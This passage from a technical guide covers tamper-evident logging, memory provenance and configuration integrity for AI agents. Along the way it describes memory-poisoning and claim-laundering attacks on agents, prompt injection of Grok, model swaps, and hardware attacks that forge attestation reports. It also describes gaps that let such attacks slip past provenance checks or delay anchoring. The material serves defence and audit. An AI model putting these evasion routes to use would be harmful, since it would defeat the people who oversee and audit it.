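| With hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 48.2 µs | 0.08 ms |
| With Merkle trees | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms |
| With anchoring | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47.6 µs | 30 ms |

No configuration raised a false alarm. The chain missed edits and deletions only at the last event, where no later event could reveal the change. The 90% figure therefore depends on which positions were tested. If a single edit were made at a random position in the log, the chain would miss it one time in 10,000.

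The simulated falsifier also did not recompute the later hashes. One who did would have defeated the bare chain every time, and the Merkle configuration too if they could also replace the stored roots. The 100% result for Merkle trees therefore holds only if the verifier has a root from before the change. The test also had a root covering every event, including the last, because 10,000 events fill exactly 100 batches. In a live log, up to 99 recent events would be in an unfinished batch, with no root to protect them.

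The fork results are the most informative because they show what anchoring adds. Each forked version was valid on its own, so the first four configurations detected none of the forks. In the full configuration, the researchers compared the forked batches with the roots already anchored for the original log, and none matched. Any other anchor that held the original roots should have revealed the same forks.

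They did not test this. They did not compare the blockchain with other anchoring methods, such as signed digests or a timestamping authority, so their finding that only the blockchain allowed neutral verification applies only to the five configurations they compared. They also did not test lost or stolen keys, deliberately malformed input, or delays and reversals on the blockchain. The detection figures come from a single run on artificial events.

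The full system slows logging only slightly. It took about 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for plain JSON logging, so the protection added about 27. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the 48 microseconds as added time, but it is the total. One event in every hundred takes far longer, up to about 30 milliseconds, because it closes a batch and the recorder must build the tree and sign a transaction. The 30 milliseconds excludes sending the transaction, which the recorder can do in the background. In a replay of 38 real events from a coding agent, the full system added about 14 microseconds per event. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event.

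For a refund that waits seconds for a model's reply and a manager's approval, none of this would be noticeable.

### The price of a shorter exposure

If the agent produces one event a second and the recorder anchors the log every 100 events, an intruder or the shop has up to 100 seconds to rewrite an event before the recorder anchors it.

Blockchains charge for computation in units called gas. Bindschaedler and colleagues made 100 anchor transactions on a test network and found that each used 91,800 gas on average. They assumed a price of 30 gwei per unit of gas on Ethereum, where a gwei is a billionth of an ether, and a price of $2,500 for one ether. The cost of one anchor is then

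```
91,800 × 30 gwei = 2,754,000 gwei = 0.002754 ether = $6.885
```

At 100 events per anchor, 100,000 events need 1,000 anchors, which cost $6,885. A *layer 2* network processes transactions more cheaply and settles the results on Ethereum. The same 1,000 anchors cost $2.30 there, assuming a gas price of 0.01 gwei.

The Ethereum figure is badly out of date. *Building on Ethereum in 2026* (2026) puts the average gas price in April 2026 near 0.5 gwei, one-sixtieth of the assumed price. Ether had fallen to about $1,350 by 6 December, according to Financial Watch's *Ether Falls to $1,242 for Lowest Price Since January 2023* (2026). At those prices, an anchor costs about 6 cents, and 1,000 cost about $62.

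| Events per anchor | Exposure at one event a second | Ethereum, original assumptions | Ethereum, 2026 prices | Layer 2, original assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $620 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $62 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $6.20 | $0.23 |

All the costs are for 100,000 events, or about 28 hours of activity at that rate. Anchoring every 100 seconds for a year would cost roughly $19,500 on Ethereum at the 2026 prices. Gas prices can swing widely within a month, so these figures are only rough.

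Anchoring only after a set number of events works poorly for an agent that records few of them. If the shop makes six refunds an hour and records one event for each, 100 events take nearly 17 hours to accumulate, and the first is exposed that whole time. The recorder should also anchor after a fixed interval, whatever the number of events. One anchor an hour would cost about $540 a year on Ethereum at the 2026 prices.

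The operator can also deliberately prolong the exposure by anchoring late. Someone outside the operator's organization has to watch for overdue anchors, as with the recorder's heartbeats.

### Whether to use a blockchain

The case for a blockchain is strongest when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust. Suppose the shop's agent delegates a task to another company's agent, which then wipes a third company's database. None of the three will accept a root from another's server, and it is too late to appoint a neutral auditor. All three can read a root on a public blockchain, and no single company can withdraw it. Fees have also fallen, so cost is much less of an objection than it used to be.

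But most companies that deal with each other have a contract, which can name an auditor or a set of witnesses before anything goes wrong. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler in that case. A blockchain also requires some advance arrangements, since verifiers need to know which account belongs to the shop and where to get the records.

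Many layer 2 networks also rely on a single company to put transactions in order, and an outage there would leave new events exposed for longer, though users can usually force a transaction through on Ethereum itself. The shop also needs to protect another key and hold a balance in a currency that fell 24% from high to low in the first week of December 2026, according to Financial Watch.

The sensible default for the refund agent would be to send the auditor a signed root every few minutes, with cosignatures from independent witnesses. A blockchain is worth adding if the agent regularly deals with agents from companies that have no contract with the shop.

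### Roots that outlast their signatures

Every method in the table relies on digital signatures, and some current signature schemes may not stay secure. In a joint statement in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected schemes but said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, US agencies stated that recent advances in AI posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptographic systems.

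If the shop's signature scheme failed, a forger could produce a root with the shop's signature and last year's date. An old signature would then prove little by itself. But a root that the auditor received last year and kept would still be good evidence, because trusting it depends on the auditor's files and the hash function, not on the signature. This is a reason to give copies of each root to several parties, even if one is enough for now.

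The shop can also sign new roots with both its current scheme and a post-quantum one. It can have a witness or timestamping authority sign its old roots again under the post-quantum scheme while the old signatures are still credible. Some of the infrastructure already exists. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a test witness with a key for ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards.

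## Recording conversations and memory that users may edit or delete

An append-only log suits payments because a shop corrects a wrong refund by making another payment and recording it. It is a poor fit for chats and agent memory because users regenerate answers, edit earlier questions and delete whole conversations, and agents keep rewriting what they remember.

An operator could log every regeneration, edit and deletion as a new event in an ordinary hash chain. That would preserve the history, but a verifier would have to replay all of it to reconstruct the current conversation. A consistency proof doesn't help, because it shows that old records are unchanged, and users are entitled to change these records. The log may also hold text that someone has a legal right to have erased.

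### Conversations that branch

VCT, the system that Xing and colleagues designed for chat services, treats one question and its answer as a single record. Each record's hash also covers the one before:

```
exchange_hash = H(previous_hash || question || answer ||
                  model settings || file details || time)
```

When a user regenerates an answer or edits a question, VCT keeps the old branch and starts a new one from the previous exchange. The last hash of every branch goes into a Merkle tree for the conversation, and the root of each conversation's tree goes into a second tree for the account. The provider and the user's device both sign the account root, so neither can rewrite the history alone.

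Suppose the shop's duty manager has two conversations with a chat assistant. In conversation A, the manager asks about the refund policy and then asks whether a $4,000 refund is allowed. The assistant answers "no", so the manager regenerates the answer and gets "yes". Conversation B is about a medical appointment, and the manager later deletes it. (The hashes are again invented.)

| Event | Conversation A | Conversation B | Account root |
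|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers "no" | One branch, ending in 91ae; root 91ae | Root 2ef9 | 47d1 |
| The manager regenerates and gets "yes" | Two branches, ending in 91ae and d504; root 6b72 | Root 2ef9 | c830 |
| The manager deletes conversation B | Root 6b72 | Deletion marker a95f | 1e06 |

Both branches of conversation A continue from the exchange about the refund policy. An investigator who receives the whole conversation can check it against the signed root and see that the manager got a "no" first.

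To delete conversation B, VCT replaces its root with a marker:

```
a95f = H("DEL_SESSION" || 2ef9 || time of deletion)
```

The provider can then remove the text. The account still shows that a conversation existed and when the manager deleted it. Anyone who kept a complete copy can prove that it is the deleted conversation, because the copy still hashes to 2ef9, the value in the provider's deletion record.

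The manager's device checks each change before signing. For the deletion, the provider sends the old root 2ef9, the time and the neighbouring hash 6b72. The device recalculates c830, the account root it already holds, then calculates 1e06 from the marker and the same neighbouring hash. If both match, nothing else in the account has changed. The device needs to store only the latest signed root and some keys, so the conversations can stay with the provider.

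### Comparing devices

The provider could still show the manager's phone one history and the laptop another. To detect this, the user synchronises both devices, pauses all chats, and lets the devices exchange their signed roots over an encrypted channel. If the roots differ, the provider has shown the devices different histories.

Honest devices can also diverge temporarily if, for example, the phone and the laptop both add to one conversation before synchronising. VCT keeps both additions as branches. It doesn't merge deletions this way, because a new message in a deleted conversation would have no clear meaning. The provider accepts a deletion only from a device that has the latest account root, and every other device must take note of the deletion before it can add anything.

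A device also rejects messages that arrive too late. If a message predates the device's last synchronisation request but was missing from the provider's reply, the device treats the omission as evidence that the provider withheld the message.

Xing and colleagues' procedure for proving equivocation to a third party allows false accusations. The third party accepts any two different account roots as proof if both carry valid signatures from the user and the provider, but every honest change also produces a new root. The manager could present c830 and 1e06, the roots from before and after the deletion, and accuse the provider of showing two histories. The third party should therefore first ask the provider for the recorded changes that lead from one root to the other.

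### What VCT costs and what it leaves unproved

Xing and colleagues timed a Python prototype on one computer, leaving out the network, the disk and the model. In a nearly empty account, most operations took about 0.3 milliseconds. In an account with 20 conversations and about 21 KB of text per exchange, adding, branching and deleting took 8.5 to 9.1 milliseconds. Merging changes from several devices took 58 milliseconds, partly because the prototype recalculates hashes that it could have stored.

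The hashes, signatures and related data added 0.9% to storage at that length of text. With test exchanges of 41 bytes, they took up three times as much space as the text. They took up 20,896 bytes in both cases, so the percentage mostly depends on how much people write. The tests don't cover years of use, during which old signed roots would accumulate. The prototype omits the prefix bytes that distinguish records from pairs of hashes, and a production version should add them.

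VCT records which model answered but does not prove it. The provider supplies the model's name, so if it secretly sends the question to a cheaper model, the user's device will sign the false name with the rest of the record. The record also omits questions that received no valid answer, so a user cannot use it to prove that the service failed at a critical moment.

Two signatures also don't protect the record if the signers collude. Xing and colleagues exclude collusion from their analysis, but it matters when the user is a company and the provider is its contractor. They could sign a new history together, unless an outsider already holds an earlier root.

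When a user shares selected exchanges, VCT copies them into a separate short chain, and the user and the provider both sign its last hash. The recipient can then detect any change to the excerpt, even after the user has deleted the original. But the new chain has no link to the rest of the conversation, so the manager could share only the "yes", and the recipient's check would pass without any sign of the earlier "no". An investigator should ask for the whole conversation, including its branches.

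### Altered memories and false memories

An agent's memory can be wrong because someone changed it after the agent stored it, or because the agent accepted something false. Suppose the refund agent's memory contains the note "customer 3310 has no standing approval", and an administrator deletes the word "no". The note no longer matches its hash, so a verifier can detect the change.

Suppose the customer falsely claims in a letter that the manager has approved all refunds up to $5,000, and the agent saves a summary. The summary will match its hash, as will any record that was false from the start. He and Yu (2026) warn in *The Cognitive Continuity Test* that intact provenance (the record of where information came from) does not by itself prevent memory poisoning.

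Summarising can also remove the evidence of who made a claim. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) describes two histories that leave an agent with the same stored memory, although only one of them authorises the claim. A reader who has only the memory can't tell whether a manager or a customer made the claim.

An audit log can create false memories in an agent that reads it. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), researchers fed an agent's log lines back into the history used to build its memory for three rounds. The memory then contained 171 permissions based only on the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 in a control run with neutral text. In nearly all the failures that came from these lines, the software that wrote the memory had misread a refusal, a referral to someone else or an order as permission.

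The rate of unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points, while the rate of legitimate actions ended 14.3 points below the control. Feeding the lines back only once had no effect. An operator may have good reasons to let an agent read its log, but should keep the log entries out of the memory that determines what the agent may do.

### Tracing a memory to its sources

One defence is to record what each memory came from. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) stores every memory as a signed entry in a Merkle log. Each entry includes its writer, a trust label and a list of its *parents*, the earlier entries that were in the model's context when it wrote the new one. Each parent has a weight between 0 and 1 that estimates how much it influenced the new entry.

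A new memory takes the least trusted label among the parents whose weight is above a threshold. The customer's letter comes from outside, so the agent's summary of it is also untrusted, even though the agent signed it with a valid key. The agent can still use the summary to answer questions. But if the agent proposes a payment whose amount or recipient depends on the summary, a gate blocks the payment or substitutes a value from a trusted source, such as the order record.

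Ouyang and Hou tested this with three scripted attacks:

| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unregistered writer plants a memory | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| A poisoned memory arrives through a permitted route, with a valid signature | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| The agent turns outside text into a memory of its own | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

MemLineage also allowed all four harmless tasks in the test. Writing a memory took about 0.21 milliseconds and checking one took 0.08. Scripts control what the attacker and the agent do, so the table shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often real attacks would succeed. In a small trial with a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the planted action in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

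The defence depends on a complete record of each memory's parents. By default, a memory with no recorded parent above the threshold counts as trusted, so an attacker who can keep the letter off the list of parents defeats the defence.

Long chains of summaries can have the same effect if another model estimates the weights. In one of the tested schedules, the first weight is 0.9 and each later weight is 70% of the one before. With a threshold of 0.3, the fourth summary inherits the untrusted label because its weight is about 0.31 (0.9 × 0.7³). The fifth summary's weight is about 0.22 (0.9 × 0.7⁴), so it becomes trusted.

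An operator can avoid this decay by giving every parent a weight of 1, but this means distrusting some memories that the outside text barely influenced. Ouyang and Hou also offer a stricter setting that blocks sensitive actions based on memories without parents. In their tests, this setting closed the first gap but blocked a legitimate instruction that the user had stored directly.

### Binding authority to origin

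In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) argues that a memory's authority should never depend on its wording or on links that an attacker can break. Louck describes three ways to *launder* an untrusted claim, or hide where it came from. The agent may summarise it in its own words, a trusted tool may repeat it, or the attacker may plant several copies that seem to confirm one another.

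In Louck's design, a monitor outside the model labels each item by the channel it arrived through, such as the user, a trusted tool or an outside document. Anything derived from an untrusted item stays untrusted, including the output of a trusted tool given that item as input. An untrusted value can determine a payment only if two independent trusted sources confirm it, or if the user approves that exact action once. If the customer's letter supplied a new card number, the shop could pay $4,000 to that card only after two such sources, such as its customer database and the bank, confirmed the number, or after the manager approved that card and amount.

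Louck compared this with other defences on eight models. The figures are the share of attacks that ended in the harmful action:

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the content for trustworthiness | 0% | 68% |
| Following recorded links | 0% | 47% |
| Authority bound to origin | 0% | 0% |

All four let through every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed, so the zeros in the last row do not come from blocking everything.

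The 47% comes from a rule Louck wrote in the style of MemLineage, not from MemLineage itself. His rule allows an action when the link to the untrusted source has disappeared, and his attacks make the link disappear when the agent summarises. MemLineage with every weight set to 1 would keep that link as long as the recorder had listed the letter as a parent. The figure therefore reflects the effect of losing the link, not how often MemLineage would lose it. In a smaller test on three models, blocking actions of unclear origin stopped attacks through summaries, but 74% of attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded.

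Louck supports the design with a proof by exhaustive search. A program checked all 3,270 reachable states of a model with three memory slots and up to two sessions, and found none in which an untrusted item caused an unapproved action. He extends the result to larger systems partly through a hand-written argument. The proof assumes the labels are correct. When Louck simulated an attacker who controlled two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. The design guards only actions, so the agent can still repeat a false memory in an answer.

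Louck's monitor keeps a hash-chained log of its decisions. Removing the log affected neither the success of attacks nor the agent's usefulness, because the log is used only for later audits.

Correct labels are not enough if part of the conversation is missing. Suppose the manager writes "refund order 71903" and then "wait, hold that one". Agents often compress long conversations to save space, and the compressed version might keep only the first message. That message did come from the manager, so it would pass a check of its origin. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) therefore requires the software that authorises an action to receive all the user's messages from the session, in their original order. A conversation log held outside the agent could supply them.

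Agents also need to correct and forget things legitimately. He and Yu point out that an authorised change and an unauthorised one can produce identical memories, so comparing the memories can't distinguish them. Their verifier also examines the evidence for the change, and returns "valid", "invalid" or, if required evidence is missing, "indeterminate". It gave the expected verdict in all 576 held-out test cases, whereas a comparison of text similarity accepted 60% of the invalid changes. The researchers generated these cases themselves, so the result mainly confirms that the code follows its rules.

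### Deleting the content and keeping the proof

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data, with exceptions such as data the organisation needs for legal claims. If the customer asks the shop to erase the letter, and the letter's text is in an append-only log, the shop must either refuse or violate the log's rule that entries are never changed or removed.

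The usual way to allow deletion is to keep the content's hash and destroy the content itself. The Agent Flight Recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues stores content apart from the small records that form the chain, so an operator could delete one item and the chain would still verify. VCT defines deletion only for a whole conversation, so a user who wants to erase one exchange would have to delete the rest with it.

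The remaining hash shows only that a record existed, so the shop may lose its best evidence about the $4,000 refund unless someone kept a copy of the letter.

Backups and write-once storage make records harder to destroy, because the shop may be unable to reach or change every copy. The shop can instead encrypt each record's content from the start and later erase the key, which makes all the encrypted copies unreadable at once. This works only if no copy of the key survives and the encryption remains secure for as long as the copies exist.

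The method also depends on where the keys come from. In the Agent Flight Recorder, a master secret generates a key for each batch of events, and the batch key generates a key for each event. These keys make it easy to show an auditor selected events, but they do not allow the shop to erase an individual record.

| Key | What it opens | What happens if the shop erases only this key |
|---|---|---|
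| Event key | One event | Nothing, because the batch key can generate it again |
| Batch key | Every event in the batch | Nothing, because the master secret can generate it again |
| Master secret | Every event | All events become unreadable, once any stored batch and event keys are gone too |
| Separate random key for one event | One event | That event becomes unreadable |

An organization that expects erasure requests should therefore create a random key for each record and store the keys where it can actually delete them. A million 32-byte keys take up only 32 MB. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that, in their scheme, a court that obtains a batch key can read every event in the batch, including those unrelated to the case. Using a random key for each record also reduces this risk.

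After the shop erases the letter, a summary in the agent's memory may still repeat the customer's name and claims, and later memories may build on that summary. Besides their use in security, MemLineage's lists of parents let the shop trace every recorded descendant of the letter. MemLineage marks a deleted memory with a *tombstone*, a log entry that gives its identifier and the reason for the deletion. The original log entry stays, but it contains only a hash, so the shop can destroy the memory's text separately.

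### When a hash is still personal data

A hash that remains after a deletion may count as personal data. EU law treats coded data as personal if someone could reasonably link it to an individual using other information. The shop's event record has a time and a tool name next to the hash, and the shop's order database may show which customer was involved. Anyone with a copy of the letter can also hash it and confirm that this customer sent it.

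Short or predictable content is at greater risk because anyone can test guesses against its hash. Erasing the encryption key does not prevent this if the recorder computed the hash from the readable text, as the Agent Flight Recorder does. If the recorder added a long random value before hashing, the shop should destroy that value along with the content. Nobody can then test a guess, or even check an old copy of the letter against the hash unless the copy includes the random value.

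Whether a hash is legally personal data can still depend on who holds it. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2025 that coded data is not necessarily personal data for every recipient. A root that covers a hundred such records probably reveals nothing about the customer to an outside auditor, while the shop's own record may still identify the customer through its time and order number. The shop would be prudent to send outsiders only roots, especially when it anchors them to a blockchain, from which nobody can remove anything. It should also delete or coarsen the identifying details stored next to the hash when it no longer needs them.

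VCT's deletion marker shows that the manager deleted a conversation and when. The date could matter a great deal if it was the day after the accountant began asking questions. But the marker does not show why the conversation was deleted. For each deletion, the shop should also record who requested it, who approved it, the reason, and the affected hash. Otherwise an operator could destroy the letter behind a disputed refund and later claim that the customer had asked for this.

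## Fixing the system's operational identity and recording every change to it

Memory is only one part of an agent's operational identity. The shop needs to fix the whole identity at a known point and record every later change as an event with a named approver.

### The manifest

A *manifest* is a signed list of the agent's components, with a hash of each. The procedure has five steps:

1. List every component that can affect what the agent does or may do.
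2. Hash each component in the exact form in which the agent uses it.
3. Put the hashes in one file, in a fixed encoding, and have the responsible people sign it.
4. Put the hash of that file in every log record.
5. Run a different configuration only after the log holds an approved transition from the old manifest to the new one.

Most mistakes happen in the second step, because the file that someone hashes is often not quite what the agent uses.

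| Component | What to hash | What a careless hash misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Every weight file, and the settings for generating text | A conversion of the weights to a smaller format before use |
| System prompt | The full text that reaches the model | Instructions that other code adds to the prompt file |
| Tools | Their code, descriptions and settings | A remote tool that its owner changes |
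| Policies | The rules and the software that enforces them | A list of exemptions in another file |
| Permissions | The rights that each server actually grants | Rights that the agent inherits from a group |
| Keys | The public keys only | A second key that someone has registered for the agent |

Memory changes too often to go in a signed list, so the recorder can put the current root of the agent's memory log in each record, next to the manifest hash. The hash of a prompt that includes today's date or the customer's name would likewise change with every conversation, so the shop should hash the fixed text and record the inserted values separately.

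A company that rents its model from a provider cannot hash the weights because it never sees them. It can record the provider's exact version name, but it has to trust that the name is accurate. A signed manifest from the provider would be better evidence, and the company could include that manifest's hash in its own manifest.

### One changed line in a system prompt

The duty manager approved the suspicious refund after seeing the question "Approve refund for order 71903?", with no amount. Suppose the agent's system prompt used to contain this line:

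*For refunds above $500, ask the duty manager and state the amount.*

On Tuesday someone deletes the last four words. The software that enforces the $500 rule is unchanged, so the agent still asks for approval, but the manager no longer learns how much money is involved. (The hashes are invented.)

| Component | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 3c8a | 3c8a |
| System prompt | 91f2 | **0d47** |
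| Tools | b66e | b66e |
| Policies | 27ac | 27ac |
| Permissions | e015 | e015 |
| Keys | 5d93 | 5d93 |
| Manifest | 48be | **c71a** |

Only the prompt's hash and the manifest's hash change. They don't show which words changed, so the shop must keep the full text of every version. The accountant can then find the missing words by comparing the text that hashes to 91f2 with the text that hashes to 0d47.

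If the shop makes this change properly, the log gains a transition record before the new prompt handles its first refund:

```
manifest:      48be -> c71a
component:     system prompt, 91f2 -> 0d47
reason:        shorter approval questions
tests:         40 sample refunds, report 8e21
written by:    customer service lead (signature)
approved by:   finance manager (signature)
takes effect:  Tuesday 09:00
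```

At least two people should sign, and one of them should be responsible for the money at risk. The agent must not hold any of their keys. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends that several people authorise each deployment of a new model, and that someone independently confirm that the authorised version is the one deployed. It also warns that senior executives can often override security controls and may influence internal reviews. If the shop's director can order the finance manager to sign, the second signature adds little, and an outside auditor would be a better second signer for the most sensitive changes.

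Now suppose nobody signed. If the software that starts the agent checks for an approved transition, the agent will not start with the new prompt, and the log will contain a refused attempt. If the shop only records the manifest hash and does not enforce it, the log looks like this:

| Record | Event | Manifest hash |
|---|---|---|
| 611 | Refund of $25 | 48be |
| 612 | Refund of $60 | 48be |
| 613 | Refund of $4,000 | c71a |
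| 614 | Refund of $18 | c71a |
| 615 | Refund of $35 | 48be |

The hash changes between records 612 and 613 without a transition record, and changes back two refunds later. The accountant knows that someone altered the configuration, roughly when, and which refunds it affected, but not who did it.

This works only if the hash is computed from the prompt the agent is actually using. If the recorder copies 48be from a settings file, it will write 48be next to all five refunds, whatever prompt the agent is using. A gateway between the agent and the model can avoid this by hashing the system prompt in each request. The prompt is short, so hashing it takes microseconds.

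Some changes can't wait for two signatures, such as one that stops the agent from sending money to a thief. The shop can let one person make an emergency change if the transition record marks it as an emergency and a second person reviews it within a day.

### Grok's system prompt in 2025

The chatbot Grok, which answers questions on the social network X, went wrong three times in 2025 after changes to its instructions. Its maker was then called xAI and is now called SpaceXSI (*Terms of Service*, 2026).

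In February, users found a new line in Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed the change. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Babuschkin wrote that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, that the company reverted it once people pointed it out, and that the system was working as it should. Users could detect the change because xAI let them read the prompt, but one employee had been able to change a public product alone, and people outside the company were the first to object.

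xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The change bypassed the company's review process and directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces. Nobody outside xAI saw the new instruction, but users noticed its effects. For several hours, Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

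xAI promised three measures: to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The statement did not include the altered text, name the person responsible or explain how they got past the review. Grok itself told a user that a "rogue employee" had done it, which is not evidence of anything. If xAI had been publishing signed manifest hashes at the time, outsiders could have confirmed when the prompt changed, and could have checked the altered text if xAI ever released it.

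The July failure, in which Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", is the most instructive for anyone building a manifest, because xAI was publishing its prompts by then. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code upstream of the bot, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, brought back old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers experimented with the instructions and identified three lines as responsible, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

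Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that that line does not appear anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. He also notes that xAI updated the repository by hand, and recommends updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

If xAI's account is right, a hash of the prompt file might not have changed in July, because the extra instructions came from elsewhere in the code. Only a hash of the finished prompt, taken just before the prompt reached the model, would reliably have revealed the change. The published files have the same limitation. xAI lists the repository as written in Jinja, a language for templates that a program fills in as it runs, so a reader sees the template and not necessarily the finished prompt.

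The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that by November 2025, xAI's public repository of system prompts covered Grok 4, Grok 3, the bot on X, a feature that explains posts, and the text that xAI adds to requests from outside developers. But in the spring of 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major laboratory that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. The repository alone can't show whether xAI was still publishing the prompts it used, because nothing links the public files to the prompts running on its servers.

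Some failures of this kind happen without a configuration change. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* reports that in August 2026, users put false accusations against Musk in their own X profiles and got Grok to repeat them. No change to the prompt was reported. A manifest would probably have matched the running system throughout, so an investigator would have needed a record of what the bot had read.

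### Signing a model

Model signing applies the same method to a model's weights, and lets whoever runs the model check that it came from the stated publisher:

1. The publisher hashes every file in the model, including the weights and the settings files.
2. The publisher lists the file names and hashes, and signs the list.
3. The user downloads the model, the list and the signature.
4. The user checks the signature with the publisher's public key.
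5. The user hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the list.

A large model can take up a terabyte, so signing software usually hashes many parts of it in parallel. The Open Source Security Foundation released a free tool for signing models in 2025. It can tie a signature to an email account or a build system through a short-lived certificate, and enter the signature in a public transparency log. A publisher can then search the log for signatures that someone else made in its name.

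A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since the publisher signed them, but not that a server is using those files. Banerjee and Aarne are concerned about *model swaps*, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the real one. They recommend signing the saved versions at each stage of development and periodically comparing the weights in use with the reference hashes.

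Companies often convert a model to a smaller numerical format to make it cheaper to run, which changes every weight file and therefore every hash. The conversion needs its own transition record, containing the hash of the original model, the version of the conversion software and the hash of the result. Otherwise an attacker could pass off a swapped model as a converted one.

### What a hardware report proves

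The shop's bank may want to know what is running on the shop's server without taking the shop's word for it. *Remote attestation* uses the processor as a witness. Details differ between manufacturers, but for a confidential virtual machine (one with protected memory) the steps are roughly these:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software that it loads. The result is the *measurement*.
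2. The bank sends the virtual machine a new random number.
3. The virtual machine creates a key pair and asks the processor for a report that covers its public key and the random number.
4. The processor adds the measurement and its own firmware version, and signs the report with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
5. The bank checks the manufacturer's certificate, the signature, the random number and the firmware version.
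6. The bank compares the measurement with the value it expects, which it or someone it trusts has calculated from the approved software.

The random number prevents the shop from replaying last month's report. The public key prevents it from substituting a report from an untampered machine, because the bank encrypts its messages to that key and only the machine described in the report can decrypt them.

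If every check passes, the bank knows that a genuine processor started this exact software and that the bank is communicating with it. The checks don't show whether the software is any good. The measurement also doesn't automatically cover the agent's system prompt, which the software may download after it starts. If the model runs on a separate graphics processor, the bank needs a report from that chip too.

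Many systems can extend the measurement to components that load later. They keep a register that software can add to but cannot reset while the machine is running:

```
new value = H(old value || hash of the component)
```

The register holds a hash chain. The virtual machine adds the manifest's hash to the register before it starts the agent, and the next report includes the register's value. The bank recomputes the chain from the list of components and checks that the result matches the reported value. The bank still depends on the startup software to add each component correctly, but the original measurement covers that software, so the bank can have someone inspect its source code.

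### Attacks on the hardware, and changes after start-up

Researchers have repeatedly broken the hardware behind these reports. In the BadRAM attack, published in December 2024, they used about $10 of equipment to make a memory module report the wrong size. AMD processors then used two addresses for the same piece of memory, which let the researchers fake a virtual machine's measurement. AMD released firmware to block the attack, which is one reason for the bank to check the firmware version.

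An attack called TEE.fail, published in October 2025, is harder to fix. The researchers put a device costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory, recorded the encrypted traffic, and used the recording to recover the signing keys of fully updated Intel machines. Anyone with such a key can sign a report containing any measurement they like. Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of their products' protection.

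These attacks require physical access to the machine. A shop that rents a server from a cloud company can't open the case, so its hardware report is fairly strong evidence. The report is weaker evidence when it comes from an AI company that owns its data centre, and this is often the kind of operator outsiders most want to check. A verifier checking such a company should ask who has physical access to the machines and treat the report as one piece of evidence among several.

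Changing the system after start-up requires no special equipment. Suppose the bank checks a report at 9:00 and an administrator replaces the system prompt at 14:00 without restarting anything. The 9:00 report is still authentic, but it no longer describes the agent. If the bank asks for a new report every hour, the administrator can still use the new prompt for most of an hour and restore the old one before the next report.

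The check therefore has to happen when the agent uses the component. A prompt should be hashed on every call to the model. Weights are too large to hash on every call, so the measured software should hash them as they load, keep them in protected memory and run the model from that same copy. If the software hashes the file on disk and then reads it again to load it, someone can swap the file between the two reads.

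### How much the checks add

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested some of these comparisons against deliberate attacks. Their system has agents from different organisations check one another's identities and permissions before they cooperate. Just before an agent's model runs, the system also compares the model, the agent's web search tool and the hash of its system prompt with approved values.

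The researchers simulated a group of organisations with offices like those of a university. They ran each attack three times with every combination of five language models and five wordings, giving 75 trials. Errors left only 67 usable trials for the altered prompt without a defence. A panel of language models judged whether each attack had been stopped.

| What the attacker changed | Stopped without the comparison | Stopped with it |
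|---|---|---|
| The model | 0% | 100% |
| The search tool | 81% | 100% |
| The system prompt | 27% | 100% |

The 81% comes from trials with the identity and certificate checks on. With no defence it was 79%, so those checks made no real difference to this attack.

The right-hand column mostly confirms that the code can tell whether two values are equal. In the middle column, attacks on the tool and the prompt sometimes failed because the agent's own model refused to do something obviously harmful. Replacing the model involves no harmful request, so there is nothing to refuse. When Nguyen and Husain substituted GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old OpenAI model, it did the work it was given. The five approved models are well behind those of late 2026. Newer models may refuse more of the altered prompts, but that would not help the shop notice that someone had replaced the model.

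The comparisons themselves are weaker than the 100% suggests:

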